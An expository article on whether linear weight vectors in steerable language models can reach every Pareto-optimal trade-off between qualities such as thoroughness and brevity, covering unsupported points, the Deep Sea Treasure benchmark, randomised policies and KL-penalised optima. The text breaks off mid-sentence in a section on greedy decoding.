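# Can a weight vector reach the trade-off a user prefers?

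## What is a weight vector supposed to do?

A steerable language model is a text-generating system whose behaviour a user can adjust at the moment of use, without retraining. Many such models take the adjustment as a list of numbers, called a weight vector. The user gives one weight to each quality an answer can have, say 0.7 to thoroughness and 0.3 to brevity, and the model should give answers that score well on the weighted sum. The idea is older than language models. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trace it to multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of decisions with several competing goals, and to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward when there is more than one kind of reward.

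Users need this kind of control because they want different things from the same question, and one answer often cannot serve them all. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how often helpfulness and concision conflict. In 77% of the answer pairs that human raters had scored on both, the more helpful answer was not the more concise one. When they trained models at a range of weights, low weights on helpfulness favoured concision, high weights favoured helpfulness, and in their main setup no weight improved both. Helpfulness and correctness disagreed in only 3% of pairs, and every weight improved both scores, so users don't need a control to balance those two.

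A harder question is whether a user can always reach the trade-off they want by setting weights. A toy example with three answers shows most of the difficulty.

### Three answers and two scores

Suppose a model can give three answers to some prompt. Answer A is an exhaustive essay, C is a single line, and B is a passable paragraph. A scorer rates each for thoroughness and for brevity. (In practice the scorer is usually a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict human ratings.) The list of scores an answer receives is its reward vector:

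- A has the reward vector (1, 0).
- B has (0.4, 0.4).
- C has (0, 1).

One reward vector dominates another when it is at least as high on every quality and strictly higher on at least one. If the model could also write a rambling paragraph D with scores (0.3, 0.3), B would dominate D, and nobody who cares about these two qualities would prefer D to B. None of A, B and C dominates another, because in any pair of them each paragraph scores higher on one quality and lower on the other.

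A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. "Always give A" is a policy. So is "toss a coin between A and C", which has an average reward vector of (0.5, 0.5). The achievable set contains every average reward vector that an allowed policy can produce, so it depends on which policies are allowed. The running example assumes that the model must settle on one answer and give it every time, which limits the achievable set to the four points A, B, C and D. The set would be larger if the model could randomise.

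The Pareto front is the set of achievable points that are not dominated. Here D is dominated, so the front consists of A, B and C. Moving along the front to gain more of one quality always means losing some of another.

### One user, one number

Three people now use the model. One is preparing for an exam and wants A. Another is reading on a phone in a lift and wants C. The third wants B, because an answer that fails completely on either criterion is useless to them.

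The reward vectors alone do not determine which answer to give. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) lists two other things that are needed. The first is a utility function, which is a rule that turns a reward vector into a single number for a given user. The second is a decision about whether to apply that rule to each outcome or to the average of many outcomes, though this makes no difference for weighted sums. For example, "take the lower of the two scores" is a utility function that describes the third user rather well. It gives 0.4 to B and 0 to both A and C.

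Linear scalarization is the special case in which the utility function is a weighted sum. With weight *w* on thoroughness and 1 − *w* on brevity,

utility = *w* × thoroughness + (1 − *w*) × brevity.

The weights are non-negative and add up to one. The table gives the results for three weight vectors, with the third user's rule in the last column.

| Answer | Reward vector | Weights 0.7, 0.3 | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0.3, 0.7 | Lower of the two scores |
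|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

The exam candidate gets A with any *w* above a half, and the phone reader gets C with any *w* below it.

*Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?* (Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) argues that what a user gets out of a policy is a single quantity, but that vectors and fronts are still useful because developers sometimes cannot, or should not, write that quantity down when they have to train. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013), an earlier paper from much the same group, calls this the utility-based approach. The rival axiomatic approach assumes from the start that the Pareto front is the solution.

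The survey uses public transport as an example. Planners want short journeys and little pollution, and they can put a price on both, but the price of pollution credits changes daily and a new plan may take too long to compute. So they compute a set of plans beforehand that contains the best one for every possible price. Once they know the day's price, they look up the matching plan. The developer of a steerable model is in a similar position, because they train the model before they know what the user prefers. In a harder example from the survey, a new train line would spoil a beautiful view and nobody can say what the view is worth, so the planners can only lay out the options and let people choose.

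On this view, the developer needs the whole front only because they don't know the user's utility function. If they knew it, they would need only one policy. If they know only that higher scores are better, they have to keep every point on the front, since each is best under some utility function of that kind. If they assume that utility is a weighted sum with unknown weights, they can discard every point that no weights favour, which in the example means B. The assumption of linear utility therefore determines which policies the developer makes available before any user has expressed a preference.

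*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual alternative, in which engineers choose some weights, train, look at the behaviour and change the weights until the result seems acceptable. One of its objections is that engineers have to guess at trade-offs that other people should be deciding. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that the end user should make the final choice, by picking among several policies that the developer has prepared. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by much the same group, applies the argument to language models and warns that a weighted sum is simple to implement but may fail to capture the behaviour people intended.

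### How the weights get into the model

The direct method is to train a separate model for every weight vector, but this takes too much compute to be practical because there are far more possible weight vectors than qualities. Developers have found three methods that need less compute.

One way is to train a single model that takes the weights as part of its input. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Directional Preference Alignment, which uses a reward model to score answers on helpfulness and verbosity. The developers draw a prompt and a weight vector, have the current model write a batch of answers (16 in most rounds), compute each answer's weighted sum, and keep only the best. They then train the model further on the answers they kept, with the weight vector written into the system prompt, the standing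 instructions that precede a user's message. Over several rounds, the model is trained on good answers for many different weights. The result dominated a standard single-reward method when scored by the developers' own reward model, but was only competitive with it when GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers.

Later systems take the weights in different forms. Lee and colleagues write them in plain English, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) describes LambdaMix, which adds one small trainable module to the model for each quality and blends the modules in the proportions the user sets, without changing the prompt. The same proportions weight the rewards during training.

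A second route postpones the mixing until training is over. In Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), *Rewarded soups*, developers start from one pre-trained model and train a copy of it for each reward. Each copy is a long list of internal parameters, written θ. To serve a user, they average the lists entry by entry:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂.

With λ = (0.7, 0.3), every parameter is 70% of the thorough copy's value plus 30% of the brief copy's. The method depends on the copies staying close to their common starting point, and on the hypothesis that the averaged models trace out the Pareto front. If the hypothesis holds, then for any user whose utility is a weighted sum of the rewards, some λ gives the best model available. The guarantee covers only these users, and the right λ need not equal a user's weights over the rewards. Rame and colleagues suggest either setting λ equal to those weights or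 finding it by testing on sample prompts.

The third route also trains one model for each quality, but it combines their predictions for each token (a word or piece of a word) as the text is written. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, raise each model's probability for a candidate token to the power of that model's weight, multiply the results, and output the token with the highest product. Say the next token could be "because" or a full stop. The thorough model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the brief model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 for the thorough model and 0.3 for the brief one, the products are about 0.43 for "because" and 0.31 for the full stop, so the explanation continues. With weights of 0.5 each, the products are about 0.28 and 0.42, so the sentence ends.

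The multiplication has a reason behind it. Developers commonly train with a KL penalty, a charge for moving a policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, with strength β. Under that penalty the best policy for a reward *R*ᵢ has a known form: the probability of an answer is proportional to

π_ref × exp(*R*ᵢ/β),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability for that answer. Raise these expressions to the powers *w*ᵢ and multiply them. Because the weights add up to one, the product is proportional to

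π_ref × exp(Σ*w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ/β),

which is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. The algebra holds for whole answers, and choosing token by token only approximates it. Shi and colleagues also prove that averaging parameters carries no such guarantee: under a KL penalty the best policy may not lie among the averaged models at all. The price of their method is running every model at every step. *MATO* (2026) is a recent relative which blends token scores by the user's weights and readjusts the blend as the text unfolds.

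All three routes are meant to produce the best policy for a weighted sum. They can differ in how close they get to it, but none of them tests whether a weighted sum was the right target for this user.

### Four ways a weight can fail the user

**No weight selects the point.** This happens with B, whose weighted sum is 0.4 whatever the weights, while the better of A and C always gets at least 0.5. The third user therefore can't get the paragraph they want by changing the weights. Roijers and colleagues describe a parallel case in their survey. A mining company can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it goes some way towards satisfying clients with different interests, but there may be no pair of prices that makes it the most valuable.

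**The weight exists but is hard to find.** If B improves slightly, to (0.51, 0.51), only weights between 0.49 and 0.51 select it. A user who sets thoroughness to 0.55 gets the exhaustive essay. Training adds further error, since a trained model only approximates the best policy for each weight. Karouzos and Aletras tested eleven weights on helpfulness, from 0 to 1. When the model read the weights from its prompt, its average helpfulness score was a little over 5 and varied by only 0.3. The score fell at three of the ten increases in the weight. With LambdaMix, the score varied by 1.9 and fell at only one step. So the training method causes part of the problem, and better methods can reduce it.

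**A weight sets an exchange rate between scores.** Roijers and colleagues formally define it as how much one unit of a score contributes to the total. At weights of 0.7 for thoroughness and 0.3 for brevity, the user would give up two and a third units of brevity for one unit of thoroughness, and what counts as a unit depends on the scorer's scale. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) defines a weight as the "relative importance" of an objective, a common phrase that Roijers and colleagues also use, but this does little to prevent the natural misreading of "0.7 thoroughness" as "70% thorough". A weight also doesn't fix an outcome. Hayes and colleagues point out that an engineer who wants twice the power output from a plant cannot simply double the reward for power.

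Conventions also differ between systems. Wang and colleagues require the squares of the weights to add up to one and allow negative values, so their user asks for helpful but less wordy answers with (0.8, −0.6). If brevity is simply verbosity with the sign reversed, that is the same request as 0.57 for helpfulness and 0.43 for brevity under the convention used here. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train the model so that its average reward vector lands near the weight vector itself, so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are closer to a request for scores of 0.7 and 0.3. They compare it with ordinary weighted-sum training in a toy task where a fisherman can either fish or gather wood, and they fault the ordinary method because one activity dominated its solutions at every weight. But maximising a weighted sum doesn't necessarily divide the activities in proportion to the weights.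 If fish and wood trade off at a fixed rate, the fisherman maximises the sum by spending all day on the more valuable one.

**The preference is not a weighted sum.** This problem overlaps with the trouble with B but is broader. A user whose utility is a weighted sum can in principle always get their favourite by entering their own weights, so anyone who prefers a point that no weights select must have some other kind of utility function. But a user with another kind of utility function may still prefer a point that some weights do select. Suppose B scored (0.6, 0.6). The third user, who judges by the lower of the two scores, would still want it, and equal weights would select it, with a weighted sum of 0.6 against 0.5 for A and C. If the best available paragraph for the next prompt scores (0.4, 0.4) again, the same weights will give this user either the essay or the single line instead.

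## Which trade-offs can no weighted sum select?

The three answers can be plotted as points, with thoroughness on the horizontal axis and brevity on the vertical axis. The essay A is at (1, 0), the single line C is at (0, 1), and the passable paragraph B is at (0.4, 0.4). No weights select B because it lies below the line joining A and C. The same test works for other sets of answers.

### The last line to touch the set

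Choose a weight *w* for thoroughness. All the points with a weighted sum of 0.3, say, lie on one straight line, because

*w* × thoroughness + (1 − *w*) × brevity = 0.3

is the equation of a line. The points with a weighted sum of 0.5 lie on a parallel line further from the origin. The weights determine only the slope of these lines, which is −*w*/(1 − *w*). At equal weights they fall at 45 degrees, and they get steeper as *w* rises. To maximise the weighted sum, slide a line of the right slope outwards for as long as it still touches an achievable point. The last point it touches is the optimum.

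With equal weights, the line reaches B at a sum of 0.4, then A and C together at 0.5. As *w* increases, the line reaches C at a lower sum and A at a higher one, but it still reaches B before A. B lies in a dent, so a ruler pushed against the points from outside touches A, C or both, but not B.

A scores *w*, C scores 1 − *w*, and B scores 0.4 whatever the weight. The scores of A and C add up to one, so the larger is at least 0.5. As long as the model must settle on one fixed answer, B therefore always loses to A or C, although neither dominates it. B is an unsupported point, meaning a Pareto-optimal point that maximises no weighted sum. The term is standard well outside machine learning. *Modeling habitat connectivity in support of multiobjective species movement*, which deals with amphibian habitats, calls the efficient solutions on the convex boundary "supported".

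The dent can be very shallow. The straight line from A to C passes through (0.5, 0.5), so a paragraph scoring (0.49, 0.49) would still be out of reach. At exactly (0.5, 0.5) it would tie with A and C at equal weights and lose at all others. With two scores, then, a Pareto-optimal point is unsupported if it lies below the straight line between two other achievable points. With more scores, it is unsupported if some weighted average of other achievable points beats it on every score. (This is a test on paper. A model could only deliver such an average by choosing its answers at random.)

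### When every Pareto-optimal point has a weight

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside the set. A filled disc is convex, but a crescent isn't. If the achievable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum. This follows from the supporting hyperplane theorem, where a hyperplane is the counterpart of a line when there are more than two scores.

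If P is a Pareto-optimal point in a convex achievable set, no achievable point is better than P on every score. The points that are better on every score, which I'll call the better region, form a second convex set that doesn't overlap the achievable set. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. The line separating these two must pass through P, because P is achievable and the better region comes arbitrarily close to it. The coefficients in the line's equation are the weights. None can be negative, because the better region extends without limit in the direction of each score, so a negative weight would eventually put part of that region on the wrong side of the line. Dividing the coefficients by their total makes them add up to one.

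The argument fails for B because the four achievable points do not form a convex set. No achievable point lies above and to the right of B, but every line through B that corresponds to a weight vector has A or C on its far side.

Grasmair (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer*, proves a version of this result for convex cost functions, and also proves that strictly positive weights always lead to a Pareto-optimal point, even without convexity. A user who gives every quality a positive weight will therefore never get a dominated answer from an exact optimiser, but some good answers may never appear, whatever the weights.

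Some trade-offs are optimal only when one of the weights is zero. If the achievable scores for thoroughness and brevity formed a quarter of a disc with radius one, the point (1, 0) would be optimal only with no weight on brevity, since even a small weight would make it worth giving up a little thoroughness for more brevity. But a zero weight can also make a dominated answer optimal. Suppose the model could write a slightly shorter essay that scores (1, 0.1). With all the weight on thoroughness, it would tie with the essay that scores (1, 0), although it dominates that essay.

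Dents can also occur in problems with infinitely many options. In a counterexample from Grasmair, the options are pairs of numbers *x* and *y* between 0 and 1, and the two quantities to minimise are *x* + *y* and 2 − *x*² − *y*². All of the infinitely many points on the edge of the square of options are Pareto-optimal, but weighted sums with positive weights select only the four corners. They select (0, 0) when the first quantity has the larger weight and (1, 1) when the second does, and all four corners tie when the weights are equal.

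Without convexity, weighted sums may select only some of the Pareto-optimal points. This matters in multi-task learning, where developers train one network on several tasks and usually minimise a weighted sum of the errors. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) examines whether weighted sums can select every Pareto optimum in this setting, at least for linear networks. If they can, the more elaborate optimisers proposed as replacements would have no inherent advantage.

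In this literature, the same front can be called "convex" or "concave". Here, a convex front is the front of a convex achievable set, so it bulges outwards or is flat. Someone who reads that front as the graph of a function, with brevity plotted against thoroughness, will call it concave, because the curve bends downwards like the top of a hill. The two uses agree when both objectives are minimised, as they are throughout Grasmair and in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018), because the front of a convex set is then also the graph of a convex function.

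"Convex hull" also has two meanings. In ordinary geometry, the hull of A, B, C and the rambling paragraph D is the triangle with corners A, C and D. Roijers and colleagues note that the multi-objective literature uses the term only for the points that some weights select, which here are A and C.

### Ten treasures, two of them reachable

In reinforcement learning, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) gave an early statement of the problem in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. They argued that a learning system should produce a set of policies approximating the Pareto front, and that the common technique of scalarisation has "fundamental limitations" for finding such policies. They also presented three benchmarks with known fronts, so that researchers could count what a method missed. The geometry was already known, and later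 authors often cite a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis for it.

The best-known test problem from this line of work is Deep Sea Treasure. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 2011 paper by Vamplew and others. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid ten squares wide and eleven deep. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and each step lowers the time score by one point. There are ten treasures, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches one. A policy therefore amounts to choosing a treasure and taking a shortest route to it. All ten choices are Pareto-optimal because a more valuable treasure is always further away and takes longer to reach.

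The table applies the straight-line test. Its third column gives the value a treasure would need to lie on the line between the nearest and furthest treasures.

| Steps needed | Original treasure value | Value needed to reach the line | Value in the convex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 42.0 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 | 15.1 |
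| 9 | 16 | 55.7 | 16.1 |
| 13 | 24 | 83.0 | 19.6 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 | 20.3 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 | 22.4 |
| 19 | 124 | – | 23.7 |

All eight intermediate treasures fall well short of the straight line between the first and last, so a weighted sum can select only those two. If the weight on treasure is below about 0.13, the submarine takes the first treasure, which is next to it. Above that weight, it goes to the bottom for the last one.

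Experiments agree with the arithmetic. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained agents with eleven weight settings, spaced 0.1 apart, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The weighted sum led only to the treasures worth 1 and 124, with seven settings giving one and four giving the other. This split matches the geometry once discounting is included. Each reward counted 10% less for every step of delay, which moves the switch to a treasure weight of about 0.30, so the four settings from 0 to 0.3 yield the small treasure and the seven from 0.4 upwards yield the large one.

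In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) ran much the same test with 400,000 training steps per setting and again got only the two extremes. *gTLO* (2022) reports the same outcome for a linear method built on deep neural networks, so a more powerful learner doesn't help.

It is unlikely that the agents simply failed to find the other treasures. The submarine can occupy only 60 squares, by Cassimon and colleagues' count, and methods that don't use weighted sums find the missing policies. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options at each step instead of a single total, found nine of the ten solutions in Shah and Jeewa's test. It missed the treasure worth 24, which is dominated by the closer treasure worth 16. At their discount rate, the first is worth 6.78 on arrival and the second 6.89.

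The last column of the table has different treasure values, which other researchers introduced to make the problem convex. With these values, each extra step adds no more treasure than the step before it, so the dent disappears. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which lists both sets of values, notes that linear weights can in principle find every solution in the convex version. The paper's method, which uses no weights, found the complete front in both versions on every run.

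Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing which version of the benchmark was used. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that weighted sums reached eight of the ten points, and says that better-chosen weights should reach all ten. With the original values, no choice of weights could do so. According to *gTLO*, researchers have generally evaluated linear methods on convex variants, so much of the published success of these methods comes from problems where weighted sums can select every trade-off. Deep Sea Treasure is still used, for instance in *SURFACE* (2026), which also runs it with weighted sums.

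Most fronts are probably less extreme than the original one. Van Moffaert and colleagues also tested a car that must rock its way out of a valley while minimizing time, forward accelerations and reversals. That front has 470 policies and both convex and concave areas. With 64 weight settings, the weighted sum found 25 undominated policies, in the convex areas. The front's shape explains only part of the shortfall, because 64 settings can give at most 64 policies, and under many of the settings the car never got out of the valley.

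### Inferring weights from a user who keeps choosing B

Instead of asking users for weights, a developer may try to infer them from the answers users choose, but unsupported points can make this impossible. Suppose the third user, who wants the passable paragraph, sees A and B and picks B. If this user maximises a weighted sum with weight *w* on thoroughness, then 0.4 must be at least *w*, so *w* is 0.4 or less. The user then sees B and C and picks B again, so 0.4 must be at least 1 − *w*, which makes *w* 0.6 or more. The first choice alone could be explained by a taste for brevity and the second by a taste for thoroughness, but no weight vector fits both.

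Estimators usually don't stop at a contradiction, because they allow for mistakes. In a common model, the probability of choosing B over A is

1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(0.4 − *w*))),

where *k* says how reliably the user picks the answer with the higher weighted sum. Suppose the user has made both comparisons equally often and chosen B every time. By symmetry, the best-fitting *w* is 0.5 for any fixed positive *k*. With *k* = 10, the fitted model gives B a 27% chance of winning each comparison, when in fact B won all of them. If the estimator can adjust *k* too, the best fit is *k* = 0, which describes someone who chooses by tossing a coin. Yet this user has been perfectly consistent.

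The estimate of 0.5 is misleading, because a model that maximises the weighted sum at 0.5 will give the user A or C, the two answers they have turned down every time. The estimate also depends on which pairs the developer showed. If three quarters of the comparisons were between B and A, the best fit at *k* = 10 would be about 0.32, and the user would get the single line. If three quarters were between B and C, the best fit would be about 0.68, and they would get the essay.

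A developer can detect the problem by comparing the fitted model's predictions with the actual choices, since a user who was choosing at random would not pick B every time. The mismatch is harder to interpret. The third user may have a nonlinear utility function, like the mine owner in the survey by Roijers and colleagues, or the scores may leave out something the user cares about. Suppose the user also values clarity, on which B scores 0.9 and the other two score 0.2. Weights of 0.3 for thoroughness, 0.3 for brevity and 0.4 for clarity then give B a total of 0.60 against 0.38 for A and C, so a weighted sum can describe this user. To tell the two cases apart, the developer could replace B with a muddled paragraph that also scores 0.4 on both thoroughness and brevity but only 0.2 on clarity. A user who wants to avoid the extremes would still choose the paragraph, while one who weights clarity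 this way would now prefer the essay or the single line.

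## Does randomising between answers remove the gaps?

So far the model in the running example has had to give the same answer every time. If it tossed a fair coin to choose between the essay A and the single line C, it would average (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than the paragraph B's (0.4, 0.4) on both qualities. The best defence of linear weights starts from this kind of randomising.

A policy that gives each answer *y* the probability π(*y*) has the average reward vector

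Σ π(*y*) × *r*(*y*),

where *r*(*y*) is the reward vector of *y*. As the probabilities vary, this average covers the whole triangle with corners A, C and the rambling paragraph D. A triangle is convex, so every Pareto-optimal average maximises some weighted sum. Here the Pareto front is the straight segment from A to C, and all of it maximises the sum at equal weights.

The coin makes B a dominated option, so it no longer matters that the weights can't select it. The third user, who judges by the lower of the two scores, gets 0.5 from the coin's average and only 0.4 from B. But someone who wants a usable paragraph may not accept an essay half the time and a single line the other half.

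Randomising also fills in the concave part of the trade-off curve in Deep Sea Treasure. A submarine that goes to the nearest treasure half the time and the furthest the other half averages 62.5 in treasure and 10 steps. That beats the treasure worth 50, which takes 14 steps. If it goes to the furthest treasure eight times out of nine and the nearest otherwise, it averages 110.3 in treasure and 17 steps, while the treasure 17 steps away is worth only 74. Mixtures of these two dominate all eight intermediate treasures.

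### Decisions that take several steps

The submarine can toss its coin on the first move and then follow a fixed route. In other problems the agent returns to the same situation many times, and it is less obvious that randomising produces a convex set. Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. The environment is in one of several states, the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A stationary policy gives each action a fixed probability that depends only on the current state, so an agent following one can't toss a coin at the start and remember the result.

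Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* that the average discounted reward vectors of all stationary policies form a convex set anyway (Proposition 3). They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and a discount factor γ below one, which shrinks each reward for every step of delay. It follows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights (Proposition 4).

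One of their two proofs uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

*x*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(state *s* and action *a* at step *t*).

The policy's value is the sum of each entry times the reward vector for that state and action, divided by 1 − γ. The value is therefore linear in *x*, so it is enough to show that the occupancy measures form a convex set, which Kallenberg proved in 1983. The total for each state must equal the share of runs that start there plus the discounted flow from other states. These balance equations are linear, so if two tables of numbers satisfy them, their average does too. Any non-negative table that satisfies them belongs to a stationary policy, which takes action *a* in state *s* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the total for *s*.

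A small example shows why averaging occupancy measures works better than averaging action probabilities. A program repeatedly chooses between adding a sentence, which earns one unit of thoroughness, and stopping, which earns one unit of brevity. Each step of delay halves the reward. If the program never stops, it earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units of thoroughness, so its value is (2, 0). If it stops at once, its value is (0, 1). The midpoint of these values is (1, 0.5). Averaging the action probabilities makes the program continue with probability one half, which earns (0.67, 0.67) and misses the midpoint. The occupancy measures count added sentences and stops, discounted by delay, and their averages over the two policies are 1 and 0.5. The program should therefore continue with probability 1/1.5, or two thirds, which earns (1, 0.5).

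The other proof is more direct. Lu and colleagues show that if no weights, positive or negative, make a policy optimal, then small changes to the policy can move its value in any direction. The straight line between two such values therefore stays within the set of achievable values.

Lu and colleagues present their result as correcting a belief, held for more than a decade, that the values of stationary policies form an irregular shape and that weighted sums must miss part of the front. They attribute this belief to the 2008 paper by Vamplew and colleagues, the survey by Roijers and colleagues and the guide by Hayes and colleagues. The correction is narrower than it sounds because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, others had already proved convexity for policies that may change over time and for policies that pick one deterministic policy at random at the start. The Deep Sea Treasure results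 also remain valid, because the agents there learned deterministic policies. Learning algorithms tend to produce these, since a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy.

The theorem applies to values from one starting state, or averaged over a fixed distribution of starting states. If users compare the values from every state separately, some gaps remain. Lu and colleagues give a two-state example of a policy that no weights select. It is dominated from the first state, but no other policy is better from both states at once. The difference between the two kinds of comparison disappears as the discount factor approaches one.

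*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sharpens the result for tasks that last a fixed number of steps. Proposition 4.1 shows that the achievable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. This excludes cases like the quarter disc, where one Pareto-optimal point needed a weight of zero. Strictly positive weights therefore select every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may randomise (Proposition 4.2). They may still miss some Pareto-optimal policies when policies must be deterministic, as they miss B.

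Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that deterministic policies reach every corner of the polytope, and that the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state. Lu and colleagues show that changing the probabilities in a single state moves the value along a straight line. So a policy usually needs to randomise in just one state to reach a point on the edge between two neighbouring corners.

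### Language models with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, a language model faces a problem with one state, in which each complete answer is an action. The coin argument applies directly, but developers usually train with a KL penalty as well. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) states the general objective as the weighted sum of average rewards minus a charge for deviating from the reference model. With the KL penalty it becomes

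*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) × *w*·*r*(*y*) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where *w*·*r*(*y*) is the weighted sum of the scores of *y*, and KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over answers drawn from π.

The best policy has the closed form that justified multiplying several models' predictions, and a short calculation shows why it is the best. Write it as

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(*w*·*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

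where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*w*·*r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*.

Substitute this into the objective, and the reference probabilities cancel:

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β × KL(π, π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the unique optimum.

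Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and β is 0.1. At equal weights, the best policy gives A and C 42% each and B 16%, with an average reward vector of about (0.48, 0.48). With a weight of 0.6 on thoroughness, A gets 79% and the average is about (0.83, 0.15). Without the penalty, every mixture of A and C ties at equal weights. Adding it breaks the tie, much as an extra reward for randomness does in an algorithm that Lu and colleagues propose.

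Developers can also set a KL budget, which allows only policies whose divergence from the reference model is at most some number *K*. Shi and colleagues start from this version, and its solution has the same exponential form. KL is a convex function of the policy, so the divergence of a mixture is at most the average of the two policies' divergences. Any mixture of two policies within the budget is therefore also within it. The average reward vector is linear in the probabilities, so the vectors achievable within the budget again form a convex set, and each Pareto-optimal one can be selected with some choice of weights.

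Even when β is fixed, the KL divergence changes with the weights. In the example, it is 0.08 at equal weights but 0.43 when thoroughness has a weight of 0.6. A developer who changes only the weights is therefore comparing policies with different KL budgets, and the resulting curve can dip below a straight line between two of its points. At a weight of 0.55, the average is (0.685, 0.287), slightly below the line between the averages for 0.5 and 0.6, which passes through (0.685, 0.290). Every point on this curve came from a weight vector, so a dip in a measured front doesn't prove that weights have missed a trade-off.

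*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a coin toss to prove convexity for language models. Its method trains one model that takes the weight vector through small add-on modules. The proof subtracts the KL penalty from every score and treats the penalty of a mixture as the average of the two policies' penalties, but the mixture's penalty is usually lower than that average. In the example, always giving A and always giving C each have a divergence of 1.10 from the reference model, while tossing a fair coin between them has a divergence of 0.41.

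This error doesn't overturn their conclusion. A mixture does at least as well as the average on every penalised score, even if it doesn't match the average exactly. The set of penalised scores may not be convex, but it becomes convex after adding all the points it dominates. Those extra points change neither the Pareto front nor the maximum of any weighted sum with non-negative weights, so weights still select every Pareto-optimal policy. The proof assumes the model can represent every probability distribution over answers.

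### Many prompts can replace the coin

A model that never randomises can still give different kinds of answer to different prompts. Suppose a developer averages scores over 1,000 prompts, each with the same three options A, B and C. If the model chooses A for 500 prompts and C for the other 500, the average is (0.5, 0.5). Changing the split can move the average along the line from C to A in steps of 0.001.

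Real prompts offer different options, but the same approach almost works. An achievable average is the sum of one reward vector per prompt, divided by the number of prompts, *N*. The Shapley–Folkman theorem implies that adding many sets together produces a nearly convex set, even when none of the original sets is convex. With *d* scores, a model can match any average that randomising achieves by randomising on at most *d* prompts and giving fixed answers to the rest. If scores lie between 0 and 1, using fixed answers for those prompts too changes each average score by at most *d*/*N*, which is 0.002 for two scores and 1,000 prompts.

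Every Pareto-optimal average therefore comes close to maximising some weighted sum. Let P be a Pareto-optimal average for models that don't randomise, and suppose a randomising model beat P by more than *d*/*N* on every score. Some model with fixed answers would come within *d*/*N* of that better average, so it would also beat P on every score, which is impossible because P is Pareto-optimal. So P falls at most *d*/*N* short of the convex front, and for some weights its weighted sum is within *d*/*N* of the maximum.

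Suppose the model chooses between an essay and a single line on each prompt. If it maximises the weighted sum, it writes the essay when *w* times the gain in thoroughness exceeds (1 − *w*) times the loss in brevity. The ratio of gain to loss varies between prompts, so as *w* rises, the model switches to essays on one prompt after another. If every prompt had the reward vectors of the running example, the model would switch on all of them at *w* = 0.5. An even split between essays and single lines would then tie with every other split, so the weights alone would not lead the model to choose it.

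This argument needs many prompts. With two scores and ten prompts, the bound is 0.2, which is large enough to allow a serious gap. With a single prompt, the bound guarantees nothing. A developer may therefore see an almost convex front on a test set, while the third user, who asks one question, can get only the essay or the single line.

### Models that cannot deliver the mixture

Even if the best policy randomises, the system may not. Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs the most probable next token. An idealised version, which always outputs the most probable complete answer, is easier to analyse. By the closed form, it picks the answer with the highest value of

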